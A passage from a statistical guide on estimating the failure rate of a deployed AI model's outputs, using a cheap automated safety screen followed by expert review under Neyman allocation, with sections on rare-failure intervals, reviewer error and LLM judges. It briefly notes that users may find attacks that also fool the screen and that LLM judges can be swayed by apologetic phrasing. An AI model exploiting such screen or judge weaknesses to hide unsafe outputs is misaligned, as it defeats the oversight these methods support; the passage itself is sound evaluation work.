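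In the example, suppose the screen flags 2% of the 100,000 outputs, and that 10% of the flagged outputs and 0.02% of the unflagged ones are unsafe. The failure rate is then 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.02%, or about 0.22%.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Screened outputs | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Unsafe outputs | 200 | about 20 |
| Standard deviation S_h | 0.300 | 0.0141 |
| W_h · S_h | 0.0060 | 0.0139 |
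| Reviews under Neyman allocation | 604 | 1,396 |
| Fraction reviewed | 30% | 1.4% |
| Screened outputs per review | 3.3 | 70 |

The unflagged stratum contains only about 20 of the 220 failures, but it receives 70% of the reviews because it is large. The variance of the estimate is 1.99 × 10⁻⁷, which makes the standard error 0.045 percentage points. Reviewing 2,000 outputs drawn at random without a screen would give a standard error of √(0.00219/2,000), or 0.105 points. Matching the two-phase standard error would take about 11,000 random reviews. At five minutes per review, the screen saves the experts about 750 hours.

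If the estimate equalled the true rate, the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, would run from about 0.13% to 0.31%. The developer would not normally get this result, because the experts will usually find no failures among the 1,396 unflagged outputs. The next section discusses this problem. Using the share of unsafe outputs among all 2,000 reviewed as the estimate would give about 3%, nearly fourteen times the true rate.

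The rule changes slightly when reviews cost more in one stratum than in another. Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* (1977) shows that n_h should be proportional to W_h·S_h/√c_h, where c_h is the cost of a review in stratum h. If flagged outputs took experts four times as long to review as unflagged ones, and so cost four times as much, the flagged share of the reviews would fall from 30% to 18%.

### Why the fractions have to be uneven

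Sorting outputs into strata achieves little unless the experts review a different fraction of each stratum. If they reviewed 2% of each, they would see 40 flagged and 1,960 unflagged outputs. The standard error would be 0.100 points, and the variance would be about 9% lower than with no screen. Neyman allocation uses the same strata and the same number of reviews, but cuts the variance by 82%.

Sampling the same fraction of each stratum can work much better in other surveys. Cochran estimates the total population of 64 large American cities in 1930 from a sample of 24. The standard error is 2.4 million people for a simple random sample and 1.4 million when the 16 largest cities form a separate stratum and both strata have the same sampling fraction, which cuts the variance by two thirds. Taking 12 cities from each stratum lowers the standard error further, to 1.0 million. Stratifying helps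 less with flagged outputs because a flag is a much weaker guide to whether an output is safe than being among the 16 largest is to a city's population. Nine out of ten flagged outputs are safe, and the variance between the strata is only 9% of the total, which limits how much equal fractions can reduce the variance of the estimate. The same limit applies to prediction-powered inference, a method covered later, if it uses only this yes-or-no flag and randomly chosen human labels.

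*Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (2025) shows that equal sampling fractions are optimal only if every stratum has the same standard deviation. Here the standard deviations differ by a factor of 21, and so do the optimal fractions. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* reaches a similar conclusion for continuous ratings, where unequal sampling fractions save the most reviews when the language model predicts human ratings well in some strata and badly in others.

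The gain also depends heavily on how many failures the screen misses. The screen in the example catches 91% of them. If it still flagged 2% of outputs but caught only half of the failures, the failure rate would be 5.5% in the flagged stratum and 0.11% in the unflagged one. Neyman allocation would then move most of the reviews to the unflagged stratum, leaving 244 for the flagged one. The variance would be 1.6 times smaller than with simple random review, instead of 5.5 times smaller. Most of the remaining variance would come from the missed failures, because their stratum makes up 98% of the traffic and the experts can check only a small part of it.

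If the flags were unrelated to failure and the developer knew it, Neyman allocation would sample the same fraction of each stratum, and the estimate would be as precise as one from simple random review. If the developer wrongly trusted the screen and kept the 604 and 1,396 split, the estimate would still be unbiased, but the 2,000 reviews would have an effective sample size of about 1,450, despite the added expense of the screen.

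A screen usually produces a score, so the developer can form more than two strata. Kono (1950), in *Note on the double sampling method*, calculated how much variance is lost by dividing a normally distributed first-phase measure into groups. Eight groups of equal size capture 96% of the variance and fourteen capture 99%, so more groups add little. Kono also notes that finer groups make the estimated share of each group less certain. These figures are only a rough guide for a safety screen, whose scores are far from normally distributed. For rare failures, it probably matters more to separate outputs that are almost certainly safe from those whose scores leave slight doubt.

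### How many outputs to screen

So far the number of screened outputs has been fixed. If screening costs c′ per output and a review in stratum h costs c_h, the expected total cost is

C = n′ · (c′ + Σ c_h W_h ν_h).

The variance has n′ in its denominator, so n′ cancels when the variance and the cost are multiplied together. The developer can therefore find the best fractions by minimising this product, and afterwards choose n′ to fit the budget. The result is

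ν_h = S_h · √( c′ / (c_h · (S² − Σ W_h S_h²)) ).

The expression S² − Σ W_h S_h² is the variance between strata. When it is large, knowing the sizes of the strata matters more, so the developer should screen more outputs and review a smaller fraction of them. The fraction should also be smaller when reviews are more expensive.

If a review costs 1,000 times as much as a screening, for instance ten dollars against one cent, the optimum is to review 68% of the flagged outputs and 3.2% of the unflagged ones. These fractions are more than twice those in the example, which suggests that 100,000 screenings were more than necessary. For the same total cost, the developer would do best to screen about 46,000 outputs and review about 2,050. This would lower the variance by only 1.5%, so the original design was close to optimal.

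More screening hardly helps here because uncertainty about the sizes of the strata accounts for only 1% of the variance. Ekman (2026), in *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling*, likewise treats the first phase's contribution to the variance as negligible when the first sample is much larger than the second. Ekman applied the method to processor design, where engineers predict a new chip's speed by simulating short stretches of a program. Engineers usually group similar stretches and simulate the most typical one from each group. With 20 such stretches, the predicted speed of two programs was off by 40% to 60%. Ekman instead simulated a large random sample of stretches on an existing design, formed strata from the measured speeds and related statistics, and ran new designs on a small sample from each stratum. This reduced the largest error to 3%. When Ekman drew several stretches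 at random from each stratum to calculate a confidence interval, the method needed about a tenth as many simulations as simple random sampling.

If experts have already labelled an old model's answers to a set of logged prompts, developers could use those labels to help sort the prompts into strata before a new model answers them. The estimate stays unbiased even if the new model fails on entirely different prompts, but then the old labels will not make the estimate more precise.

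If a review costs less than about 460 times as much as a screening, the formula gives a flagged fraction above 100%. The developer should then review every flagged output and recalculate the fraction for the unflagged ones. Commandeur gives the formula for this case, in a survey where every questionnaire that comes back counts as fully measured and only non-respondents need an interview. With stratum 1 fully measured and stratum 2 sampled, the optimal fraction is

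ν₂ = S₂ · √( (c′ + c₁W₁) / (c₂ · (S² − W₂S₂²)) ).

In Commandeur's example, mailing a questionnaire costs €0.10, processing a reply costs €0.40, and interviewing a non-respondent and processing the answers cost €4.50. Half of the recipients reply. To match the precision of 1,000 complete answers, the researchers should mail 1,870 questionnaires and interview 341 of the 935 people who do not respond. In the safety example, if a review costs 100 times as much as a screening, the developer should review all flagged outputs and 5.5% of the unflagged ones.

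Kono asked when two-phase sampling is better than spending the whole budget on simple random review. Two-phase sampling has no advantage if the cheap measure is uncorrelated with the expensive one, if the strata do not differ on the cheap measure, or if the first sample is no larger than the second. Otherwise, it depends on cost. In the safety example, two-phase sampling is better if screening an output costs less than about half as much as reviewing it. If the screen catches only half of the failures, the limit drops to about 16%. An automatic classifier costs far less than either limit, but paying junior staff to read every output might not.

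### Allocating reviews before the failure rates are known

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation in each stratum, which depends on the failure rates the developer is trying to estimate, so the developer has to guess it. A wrong guess does not bias the estimate, and a moderately wrong one reduces precision only slightly. In the example, any split that gives the flagged stratum between 300 and 1,000 of the 2,000 reviews keeps the standard error below 0.049 points, compared with 0.045 for the best split.

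The screen's scores can provide a guess at the variance used to allocate labels. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), an LLM judge gives each output a score s, which is treated as the probability of a positive human label. The variance of that label is then s(1 − s), so setting the allocation requires no human labels. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) has a substitute model answer each question ten times. Questions whose answers vary in meaning to a similar degree go into the same stratum, and the consistency of the answers provides a rough variance for allocating the labels.

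Both methods depend on a model being unsure about the outputs it may misjudge. If a judge gives harmful outputs a score of exactly zero, s(1 − s) is also zero, and Neyman allocation sends none of them to an expert. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* requires at least two labels in each stratum so that none goes unlabelled. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) analyses the same weakness in decisions about whether to adopt a new version of a model. Neyman allocation may never label prompts the judge is certain about, even when the decision requires some labels as a safeguard. A common remedy is to distribute part of the reviews by Neyman allocation and the rest uniformly. This gives every prompt some chance of review, although in the worst case a half-and-half mixture needs nearly twice as many draws as the best design.

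The standard deviations can also be estimated from a pilot. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), people check ten outputs from each stratum, and the results determine how the remaining labels are allocated. A stratum with no errors in its pilot would have an estimated standard deviation of zero, so the procedure adds half an error to the count and one output to the sample size. Ten outputs may be enough when errors are common, but not when they are rare. Ten unflagged outputs will almost certainly all be safe, which makes the adjusted failure rate 0.5/11, or 4.5%, over 200 times the true rate. If the flagged pilot had one failure, the rule would give the flagged stratum only 74 of the 2,000 reviews.

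| Division of the 2,000 reviews | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error (points) | Random reviews for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | about 40 | about 1,960 | 0.105 | 2,000 |
| Same fraction of each stratum | 40 | 1,960 | 0.100 | 2,200 |
| Pilot of ten per stratum | 74 | 1,926 | 0.077 | 3,700 |
| Half to each stratum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.048 | 9,500 |
| Half uniform, half Neyman | 322 | 1,678 | 0.048 | 9,600 |
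| Neyman allocation | 604 | 1,396 | 0.045 | 11,000 |

A developer who knows nothing about the failure rates would therefore do better to split the reviews evenly than to rely on a tiny pilot. The half-and-half mixture also does well here, with a variance only about 15% above the minimum.

### Reviewing in waves

A developer can also learn the failure rates along the way by sending out the reviews in several waves and recalculating the allocation after each one. Statisticians call this multiwave sampling. Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2021), in *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R*, present software for this method, which they consider more effective than guessing the standard deviations from earlier surveys or an easily obtained related measure.

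The software uses Wright's version of Neyman allocation, which gives whole numbers of reviews. Wright adapted it from the method the United States uses to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Every stratum starts with two reviews. Each further review goes to the stratum with the highest value of N_h·S_h/√(k(k + 1)), where N_h is the size of the stratum and k is the number of reviews it already has. This value falls as a stratum receives reviews, so later reviews can go to other strata.

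If a stratum receives too many reviews in the first wave, later waves cannot undo them. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with measurements of three species of iris. They plan to measure 40 flowers, and the first 30 happen to include 16 of one species. The updated calculation calls for only 9 of that species, so the other two get a combined total of 24 measurements instead of 31. A small first wave reduces this risk but also gives the developer less information about the strata.

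Adjusting the allocation can also cause bias if the developer simply pools the labels from all waves. Suppose experts review 700 unflagged outputs, stop if all are safe, and review another 1,400 if they find a failure. The extra reviews tend to lower the estimate when the first wave happens to contain a failure, but no later reviews can raise it when the first wave happens to contain none. If the true failure rate is 0.02%, the pooled estimate for this stratum averages only 0.0084%.

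*M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kluger and Bates, 2026) describes a procedure that avoids this. Before each wave of expert review, a rule fixed in advance assigns every screened output a probability of review based on the labels collected so far. A computer then draws a random number for each output to decide whether it goes to an expert. Experts do not review an output again if it is selected in a later wave.

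Each wave provides its own estimate. An output reviewed in the first wave is weighted by one divided by its probability of review in that wave. For an output reviewed in the second wave, the weight is one divided by the chance that it was not selected in the first wave and was then selected in the second. If its review probabilities in the two waves were 1% and 0.5%, the weight is 1/(0.99 × 0.005), or about 202. Each wave's estimate is right on average, given everything known before the wave, so an average of these estimates is too, as long as the developer fixes each wave's share of that average beforehand. Some earlier multiwave designs based an output's weight on its total chance of review over all waves. Kluger and Bates use separate weights for each wave because this lets them prove that their confidence intervals are valid in large samples.

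The proof requires every probability to stay above some fixed minimum and below a matching maximum. The stopping rule in the example of 700 reviews breaks this condition because it sets the probability for the second wave to zero if the first wave finds no failures. The rule for each wave may use only labels from earlier waves, and it must give outputs with the same screening data the same probability. It must also stabilize as the sample grows, not change erratically from one sample to the next. The developer sets the probabilities, so they can check the first two conditions directly, but the last is harder to judge with few failures.

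Kluger and Bates propose a uniform random sample for the first wave and suggest, as a starting point, weighting each wave in the average by its expected size. This would work poorly for rare failures. In the example, a uniform first wave of 500 reviews would include only about ten flagged outputs and one failure. Even if the remaining 1,500 reviews followed the ideal allocation, the variance would be only about 2.6 times smaller than with simple random review. Giving the first wave a weight of 6% instead of 25% would make the variance about 4.3 times smaller. A developer who already has a rough idea of how well the screen works could avoid most of this loss by starting with an uneven first wave.

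The alternatives to multiwave sampling that Kluger and Bates discuss also have drawbacks. A developer can use a pilot to set the allocation and then discard the pilot's labels, which keeps the analysis simple but wastes reviews. In another design, outputs arrive one at a time, and the developer decides immediately whether to review each one and cannot return to an output that later looks informative. Multiwave sampling lets the developer return to earlier outputs if the developer has stored the screened outputs.

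Experts work in batches, so very frequent updates are rarely practical. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes choosing each new label by drawing a plausible variance for every stratum, based on the labels so far. Its theory assumes that each label arrives before the next is chosen. The paper warns that small pilots, delayed labels and batches can distort the early allocation, and it recommends a minimum number of reviews in every stratum.

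## What goes wrong when failures are rare

The standard error of 0.045 points in the worked example is an average over many possible samples, and few individual samples are close to that average. The experts review 1,396 of the 98,000 unflagged outputs. About 1 in 5,000 unflagged outputs is unsafe, so the reviews contain 0.28 failures on average. In practice the experts find none, one or, rarely, two. If they also find 60 failures among the 604 flagged outputs they review, the results are as follows.

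| Failures found among unflagged outputs | Chance | Estimated failure rate | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 0.20% | 0.15% to 0.25% |
| One | 21% | 0.27% | 0.12% to 0.41% |
| Two | 3% | 0.34% | 0.14% to 0.54% |

Each unflagged output that the experts review represents 70 in the first-phase sample, so finding a single failure among them adds 0.07 percentage points to the estimate, about a third of the true rate of 0.22%. It also triples the width of the interval. A developer who repeated the measurement every month would see long runs of steady estimates with an occasional jump, even if the model never changed.

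The most common result, a sample with no failures among the unflagged outputs, is also the most misleading. The usual interval is based on a variance calculated from each stratum's observed failure share. A share of zero gives a variance of zero, so the unflagged 98% of traffic adds nothing to the interval's width, as if it were known to be perfectly safe. But by the rule of three, 1,396 safe outputs show only that the failure rate among unflagged outputs is probably below 0.21%. Unflagged failures could therefore add as much as 0.21 percentage points to the estimate, which is about the size of the whole failure rate.

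Suppose the screen is worse than the developer thinks and 1 in 1,000 unflagged outputs is unsafe, perhaps because some users have found attacks that also fool the screen. The true failure rate is then 0.30%. The experts have a 25% chance of finding no failures among the unflagged outputs, in which case the developer would publish the same interval of about 0.15% to 0.25%, which does not contain the true rate.

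### Intervals that allow for unseen failures

An exact interval for one stratum comes from the binomial distribution. Its upper end is the highest failure rate at which a result as low as the observed one would still have a small chance, such as 2.5%. For zero failures, this is the calculation behind the rule of three. To combine two strata, the developer can split the 5% chance of error equally between them, calculate an exact 97.5% interval for each, multiply the ends of each interval by that stratum's share of traffic, and add the two lower ends and the two upper ends. The combined interval is valid whatever the true rates are, apart from the slight uncertainty about the sizes of the strata. It is wider than necessary because it allows for both rates being at the same end of their intervals at once.

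A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution for each stratum's failure rate before any reviews. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a safe output to each stratum's results. The developer updates the distributions with the review results and draws many pairs of failure rates from them, one rate per stratum. The developer then adds the rates in each pair, weighted by their strata's shares, and takes the middle 95% of the totals.

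The table compares the methods when the flagged reviews contain 60 failures and the unflagged ones contain none. The last two columns give the share of all possible samples in which each method's interval contains the true rate.

| Method | Interval | If 1 in 5,000 unflagged outputs is unsafe | If 1 in 1,000 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0.15% to 0.25% | about 89% | about 76% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.16% to 0.38% | about 96% | about 97% |
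| Exact intervals, combined | 0.15% to 0.57% | over 99% | over 99% |

The Jeffreys interval does well here, but its upper end depends heavily on the prior. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the upper end is 0.46% instead of 0.38%. The uniform prior also raises the estimate by 0.07 percentage points, exactly as if the experts had found one failure among the unflagged outputs. A developer should therefore choose the prior before seeing the results and publish it with them. Reporting the strata separately also helps. Here, flagged outputs contribute about 0.20 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and unflagged outputs probably add no more than 0.21.

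Only more reviews of unflagged outputs can narrow the range much. Twelve months of reviews at the same rate would cover about 16,750 unflagged outputs, including 3.4 failures on average, which is enough for a rough estimate. But pooling the months works only if the model, the screen and the traffic stay much the same, which a developer who releases a new model every few months cannot assume.

Medical surveys face the same difficulty. In *Quantitative Checklist for Autism in Toddlers (Q-CHAT)*, researchers sent parents a questionnaire, then invited every child with a very high score for a full assessment, but only about 1% of the 3,300 children in the lowest-scoring group. Of those invited from the lowest group, 32 came, so each stood for about 103 children. Even if none of the 32 had autism, the 95% upper bound on the autism rate in that group would be about 9%, or nearly 300 children. The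 full assessments identified 11 possible cases across all groups.

### Reviewing only the flagged outputs

Reviews of unflagged outputs are needed to estimate how many failures the screen misses, even though nearly all of them find nothing. If experts reviewed 2,000 flagged outputs and no unflagged ones, they would find about 200 failures. That 10% is the screen's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, and it is 45 times the failure rate. Multiplying it by the 2% of outputs that the screen flags gives 0.20%, the rate of failures that the screen catches. This is close to the true rate only because the screen in the example misses few failures, which the developer could not know from flagged outputs alone.

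Verification bias also distorts estimates of the screen's quality. In the two-phase sample, the experts find on average about 60.4 failures among the flagged outputs and 0.28 among the unflagged ones. Dividing 60.4 by the total suggests that the screen catches 99.5% of failures, but with the correct weights the figure is 91%. In *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests*, Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues start from the correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 and work out how many people with negative results to examine. Examining fewer of these people saves effort, but the correction can't be made without examining some.

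Dementia researchers have often given everyone in a survey a short memory test, then sent those who did badly to a doctor without examining anyone who passed. Alzheimer's Disease International's *World Alzheimer Report 2015* found that 77% of the prevalence studies in its analysis used two or more phases, but only 17% of those both sampled the people who passed the test and weighted the results properly. Among studies since 2005, the figure was 11%. According to the report, the faulty studies tend to underestimate dementia prevalence and overstate their own precision.

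Chaimowicz and Burdorf (2015), in *Reliability of Nationwide Prevalence Estimates of Dementia*, tried to work out how much this matters in Brazil. The three most reliable surveys had reported that 7.1% to 8.3% of people aged 65 and over had dementia. After adjustment for the accuracy of the screening, the range was 15.2% to 16.3%. In one survey, 16% of participants failed the screening tests, and 62% of those whom doctors then examined had dementia. So did 3.8% of a random sample of those who had passed. The weighted estimate for that survey's participants, who were 60 and over, is

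0.16 × 62% + 0.84 × 3.8% = 13.1%,

and people who passed the screening account for about a quarter of it.

The adjusted figures are uncertain. One of the three surveys examined nobody who had passed the screening, so Chaimowicz and Burdorf assumed that 10% of those people had dementia, a figure they describe as arbitrary. More than half of that survey's adjusted rate comes from this assumption. In another survey, 3.3% of the people examined after passing had dementia. The published accuracy figures imply that this was one person out of about 30, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.1% to 17%. The published sensitivities of the screening, 94% and 99% in the two surveys that examined people who had passed, also appear to come from unweighted counts. In the survey with the 13.1% estimate, weighting would lower the sensitivity from 94% to about 76%.

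Multi-stage screening can underestimate prevalence when each stage follows up only the positives from the one before. In *The validation of a three-stage screening methodology for detecting active convulsive epilepsy*, a clinical survey of 4,442 people found 35 cases. The first stage of screening detected 20 of them, and the full three-stage procedure detected 17. The procedure produced no false positives, but its prevalence estimate was still less than half the true prevalence.

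The bias is not always large. *The Incidence of Dementia in England and Wales* reports on a British study that examined a sample of people who had passed the screening. The study's rates of new dementia cases were of the same order of magnitude as those from Dutch and French studies that had assumed nobody who passed had dementia.

Several estimators remove the bias. One weights each examined person, and another, called imputation, fills in a predicted diagnosis for everyone the doctors did not examine. Alonzo and Pepe compared them in simulations in *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies* (2003) and preferred a "semiparametric efficient" estimator, which was more robust than the others and about as precise. With only two strata and no other information about the outputs, weighting and imputing each stratum's average give the same estimate, so the choice between them matters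 only when the developer also uses detailed scores or features of the prompts.

### When two phases beat one

Medical statisticians have argued for decades about whether a properly analysed two-phase survey is worth the trouble. Tenenbein's paper of 1970, which *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* cites as an early treatment of the problem, chose the sizes of the two samples to balance cost and precision. In Tenenbein's design, the second sample is a plain random part of the first, with the same fraction from each stratum. Its advantage depends on K, the squared correlation between the cheap label and the accurate one, which equals the share of the variance that lies between the strata. Two phases beat one only if the accurate measurement costs more than

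(1 + √(1 − K)) / (1 − √(1 − K))

times as much as the cheap one. In the safety example K is 0.09, so a review would have to cost at least 43 times as much as a screening. With uneven fractions, twice as much is enough.

Shrout and Newman (1989), in *Design of Two-Phase Prevalence Surveys of Rare Disorders*, worked out the best design when doctors must examine everyone who screens positive. They concluded that, for a given prevalence and screen, the value of the first phase depends on its cost relative to the diagnosis. In the safety example, reviewing all 2,000 flagged outputs would use up every review. A developer who wants to read every flagged output could instead screen only about 31,000 outputs, review all of the roughly 630 that the screen flags, and spend the other 1,370 reviews on unflagged ones. The variance would be only 2% higher than with the original design.

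In psychiatry, the gains from two-phase sampling were often disappointing. Using a mathematical model and data on 3,258 residents of Edmonton, Canada, Newman, Shrout and Bland found in *The efficiency of two-phase designs in prevalence surveys of mental disorders* (1990) that a two-phase design can improve precision, but that in some applications the gain may be too modest to justify the complexity. McNamee wrote in *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) that efficiency doesn't necessarily justify two phases, though the wish to find patients for treatment or a later trial might. Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues showed in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (2012) that if the screen is right 80% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and the diagnosis costs only five times as much as the screen,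 one phase is more precise than two once the prevalence reaches 10%.

The variance formulas from the previous section show why AI safety is a more favourable case. The table compares the variance of the best two-phase design with that of diagnosing or reviewing a simple random sample at the same total cost.

| Share of cases | Screen | Cost of a diagnosis or review, in screenings | Two-phase variance |
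|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Right 80% of the time | 5 | About the same |
| 5% | Right 80% of the time | 5 | 3% lower |
| 10% | Right 80% of the time | 100 | 29% lower |
| 0.22% | The safety example | 5 | 45% lower |
| 0.22% | The safety example | 1,000 | 81% lower |

The screen in the safety example catches 91% of failures and flags only 1.8% of safe outputs. A psychiatric questionnaire that wrongly flags 20% of healthy people gives doctors far more false alarms to check, and if it takes half an hour to answer, the screening is slow too. The result in the last row also depends on the screen being as good as the developer believes. As the previous section showed, a screen that catches only half of the failures loses most of the advantage.

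McNamee's second reason also applies to AI developers. The two-phase sample contains about 60 failures that engineers can study and fix, whereas 2,000 outputs drawn at random would include about four unsafe ones.

### Errors by the reviewers

So far the experts' labels have been correct. Let r be the reviewers' sensitivity, the share of unsafe outputs that they call unsafe, and f their false positive rate, the share of safe outputs that they call unsafe. A fraction θ of outputs is unsafe and contributes rθ to the measured rate. The remaining 1 − θ is safe and contributes f(1 − θ). The measured rate is therefore

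m = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use this equation in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* to estimate how common harmful posts are on Pinterest, with a language model labelling the posts. They point out that when violations are rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the sensitivity. Missing a tenth of the failures lowers the measured rate by a tenth, however rare failures are. But false positives come from safe outputs, which make up nearly all outputs, so the error they add grows without limit relative to θ as θ shrinks. In the example, reviewers who catch every failure but wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 safe outputs as failures would measure a rate of 0.32% instead of 0.22%, which is 45% too high.

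A two-phase design makes these mistakes more noticeable. Among the 1,396 unflagged reviews, experts with a false positive rate of 0.1% would report an average of 1.4 false failures, compared with 0.28 real ones. Five out of six failures they report in that stratum would be false, and each false one would add 0.07 percentage points to the estimate. The standard error would roughly double, from 0.045 to 0.094 percentage points.

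The easiest defence against false positives is to have a second expert check every output that the first calls unsafe, which takes about 60 extra reviews. If the two experts err independently and an output counts as a failure only when both call it unsafe, the false positive rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. If each expert catches 90% of failures, sensitivity also falls, from 90% to 81%. The estimate would then be 19% too low, compared with 35% too high with a single expert.

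The developer can also correct the estimate afterwards. Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which is named after the epidemiologists who published it:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f).

With m = 0.319%, f = 0.1% and r = 1, the correction recovers a failure rate of 0.22%, but f is hard to estimate precisely enough. Suppose a panel of senior experts confirms that 5,000 outputs are safe, and ordinary reviewers have wrongly called five of them unsafe. The estimate of f is 0.1%, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%. The corrected failure rate could be from 0.09% to 0.29%, even before allowing for the sampling error in m. If the estimate of f exceeds m, the corrected rate is negative. Pinterest applies the correction only when f is large enough relative to the measured rate to matter.

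The outputs used to estimate r and f also have to come from the same random selection as the reviews, as Dobi and colleagues insist. Reviewers make more mistakes on borderline outputs, which a screen also flags more often. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark as failures 2% of the safe outputs in the flagged stratum but only 0.01% of those in the unflagged one. Then f is about 0.05% over all traffic, and the measured failure rate would be 0.27%. A developer who checked the reviewers only on flagged outputs would use 2% for f and get a corrected rate below zero. Correcting each stratum separately, with its own error rates, avoids this.

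If a language model replaces the reviewers, superficial features can affect the labels. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* cites a 2025 test of 11 LLM judges by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in which apologetic or wordy phrasing substantially changed the verdicts on whether content was safe. Such errors are a particular problem when comparing two models. If the new model apologises more often, r and f also change, and the measured rate can fall even though the true rate has not.

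### What disagreement between reviewers reveals

Developers without a panel to settle the right answer often report the percentage of outputs on which their reviewers agree. When failures are rare, this overall agreement is almost meaningless. Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% of failures and wrongly call 0.1% of safe outputs unsafe would agree on 99.8% of random outputs from the example. They would agree on only 43% of the outputs that at least one of them called unsafe. The second percentage is much more informative about the failure rate, and a developer should publish it too.

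Two careful experts can disagree without either making an error because they read the same rule differently, for instance on whether general facts about a poison count as help with poisoning someone. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) cites work by Guerdan and colleagues (2026) showing that the usual ways of validating LLM judges can hide cases where the right label is truly indeterminate. At Pinterest, specialists who re-examine false positives typically find borderline material, which the company counts as error because its metric is tied to the written policy. A developer with a vaguer rule could report a range. If all the experts call 40 of the 604 flagged outputs unsafe and disagree about another 40, the flagged stratum contributes 0.13% on the strict reading and 0.26% on the broad one. Neither more reviews nor the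 Rogan-Gladen correction will narrow that range, although a clearer rule might.

Repeat reviews can reveal error rates without reference answers, but only under strong assumptions. Bekmetjev and colleagues examine a design in which the same fallible test classifies some people twice. In the simplest version, the test has the same accuracy a for sick and healthy people, and its two results err independently. The two results then differ with probability 2a(1 − a), whether or not the person is sick. The share of differing results therefore gives a, and the Rogan-Gladen formula then gives the prevalence. Repeat testing has a standard error 2.8 times smaller than the better of the one- and two-phase designs when a gold-standard diagnosis costs 100 times as much as the test, the test is 95% accurate and 1% of people are ill.

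The method is weakest for rare conditions and poor tests. In one simulation with a prevalence of 0.1% and a test that was 80% accurate, the average estimate was 3.0%, thirty times the true value. The method is also inaccurate when the test's accuracy differs greatly between sick and healthy people. With a prevalence of 40%, a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) of 80%, the average estimate was 52.6%.

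For the two reviewers in the safety example, the equal-accuracy version would give 0.18% on average, compared with a measured rate of 0.30% and a true rate of 0.22%. It removes nearly all the false positives, because they cause most of the disagreements, but it still doesn't count the failures that the reviewers miss. If both reviewers make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the method corrects nothing.

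### Latent-class models

Latent-class models extend this idea to several ratings per output. They treat the true label as unknown and estimate the failure rate and the raters' error rates together, by finding the values that best fit the ratings. With three or more ratings per output, sensitivity and specificity no longer have to be equal. The standard model still assumes that the ratings are independent given the true label, so if one rater mislabels an output, the next rater is no more likely to mislabel it than any other output with the same true label.

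Zhang and Martinez tested this assumption on 52,500 judgments by seven open language models, which decided whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged each item ten times under each of three prompts. On the easier of two sets of questions, the ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudged an item once usually misjudged it every time.

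This biases the estimates as well as widening the interval. When nearly every item gets either ten positive ratings or none, the standard statistical model estimates that the rater's error rate is close to zero and that the prevalence is the share of items rated positive. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, it underestimated the total error rate, and its 95% interval for the false positive rate excluded the value based on human labels.

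Zhang and Martinez propose a model with an additional parameter for the correlation between ratings of the same item. Its 95% intervals contained the prevalence measured from human labels in about 90% of cases. The model generally needs at least five ratings per item, and it works badly if the rater accepts true and false items at similar rates. When the acceptance rates differed by less than 0.2, the estimated prevalence was off by 34 percentage points on average.

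In three such difficult settings, revealing the true labels of 5% of the items (five to seven items) cut the average error in the estimated prevalence from 29 percentage points to 3. Zhang and Martinez note that this overstates the benefit, because they chose the labelled items so that the share of positives among them was close to the true share. Their problem was also easier than a safety evaluation, because between a quarter and a half of their items were positive. In traffic with a failure rate of 0.22%, five randomly chosen items would almost certainly all be labelled "safe". Human experts may make less similar mistakes than repeated runs of one model, but they work from the same written rule and can misread it in the same way.

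Zhang and Martinez recommend design-based methods when a random sample of reliable labels is available and only the overall rate matters, because these methods need fewer assumptions. This suggests adding a third phase to a safety evaluation. The developer would define the correct label as the verdict of a panel, such as the majority of three senior experts. Single reviewers would read the 2,000 outputs, and the panel would then read every output the reviewers called unsafe and a random sample of those they called safe, with weights as before.

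The panel's sample has the same weakness as the experts' sample of unflagged outputs. If single reviewers catch 90% of failures, about six of the roughly 550 flagged outputs they call safe are unsafe. A panel that rereads 100 of those 550 can expect to find about one. The problem is worse for the 1,396 unflagged outputs, where single reviewers would miss an average of about 0.03 failures and the panel would almost never see one.

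## Experiments in which the true rate was known

A developer who measures a failure rate on live traffic never learns how far off the estimate was. Researchers can measure this error by testing the same design on data for which they already have every label. They hide the labels, use the design to choose a few hundred to reveal, and calculate an estimate and an interval from those alone. Then they compare the result with the true rate and repeat the process with a new random selection, usually hundreds or thousands of times.

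Two numbers summarise the repetitions. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap between the estimate and the true rate, so it includes both bias and random variation. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contained the true rate, which should be about 95% for a 95% interval. Coverage alone isn't enough to judge an interval, because one from 0 to 100% always contains the true rate.

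In the worked example, the screen only sorted outputs into strata. Many of the experiments below also use an LLM judge's scores in the estimate itself.

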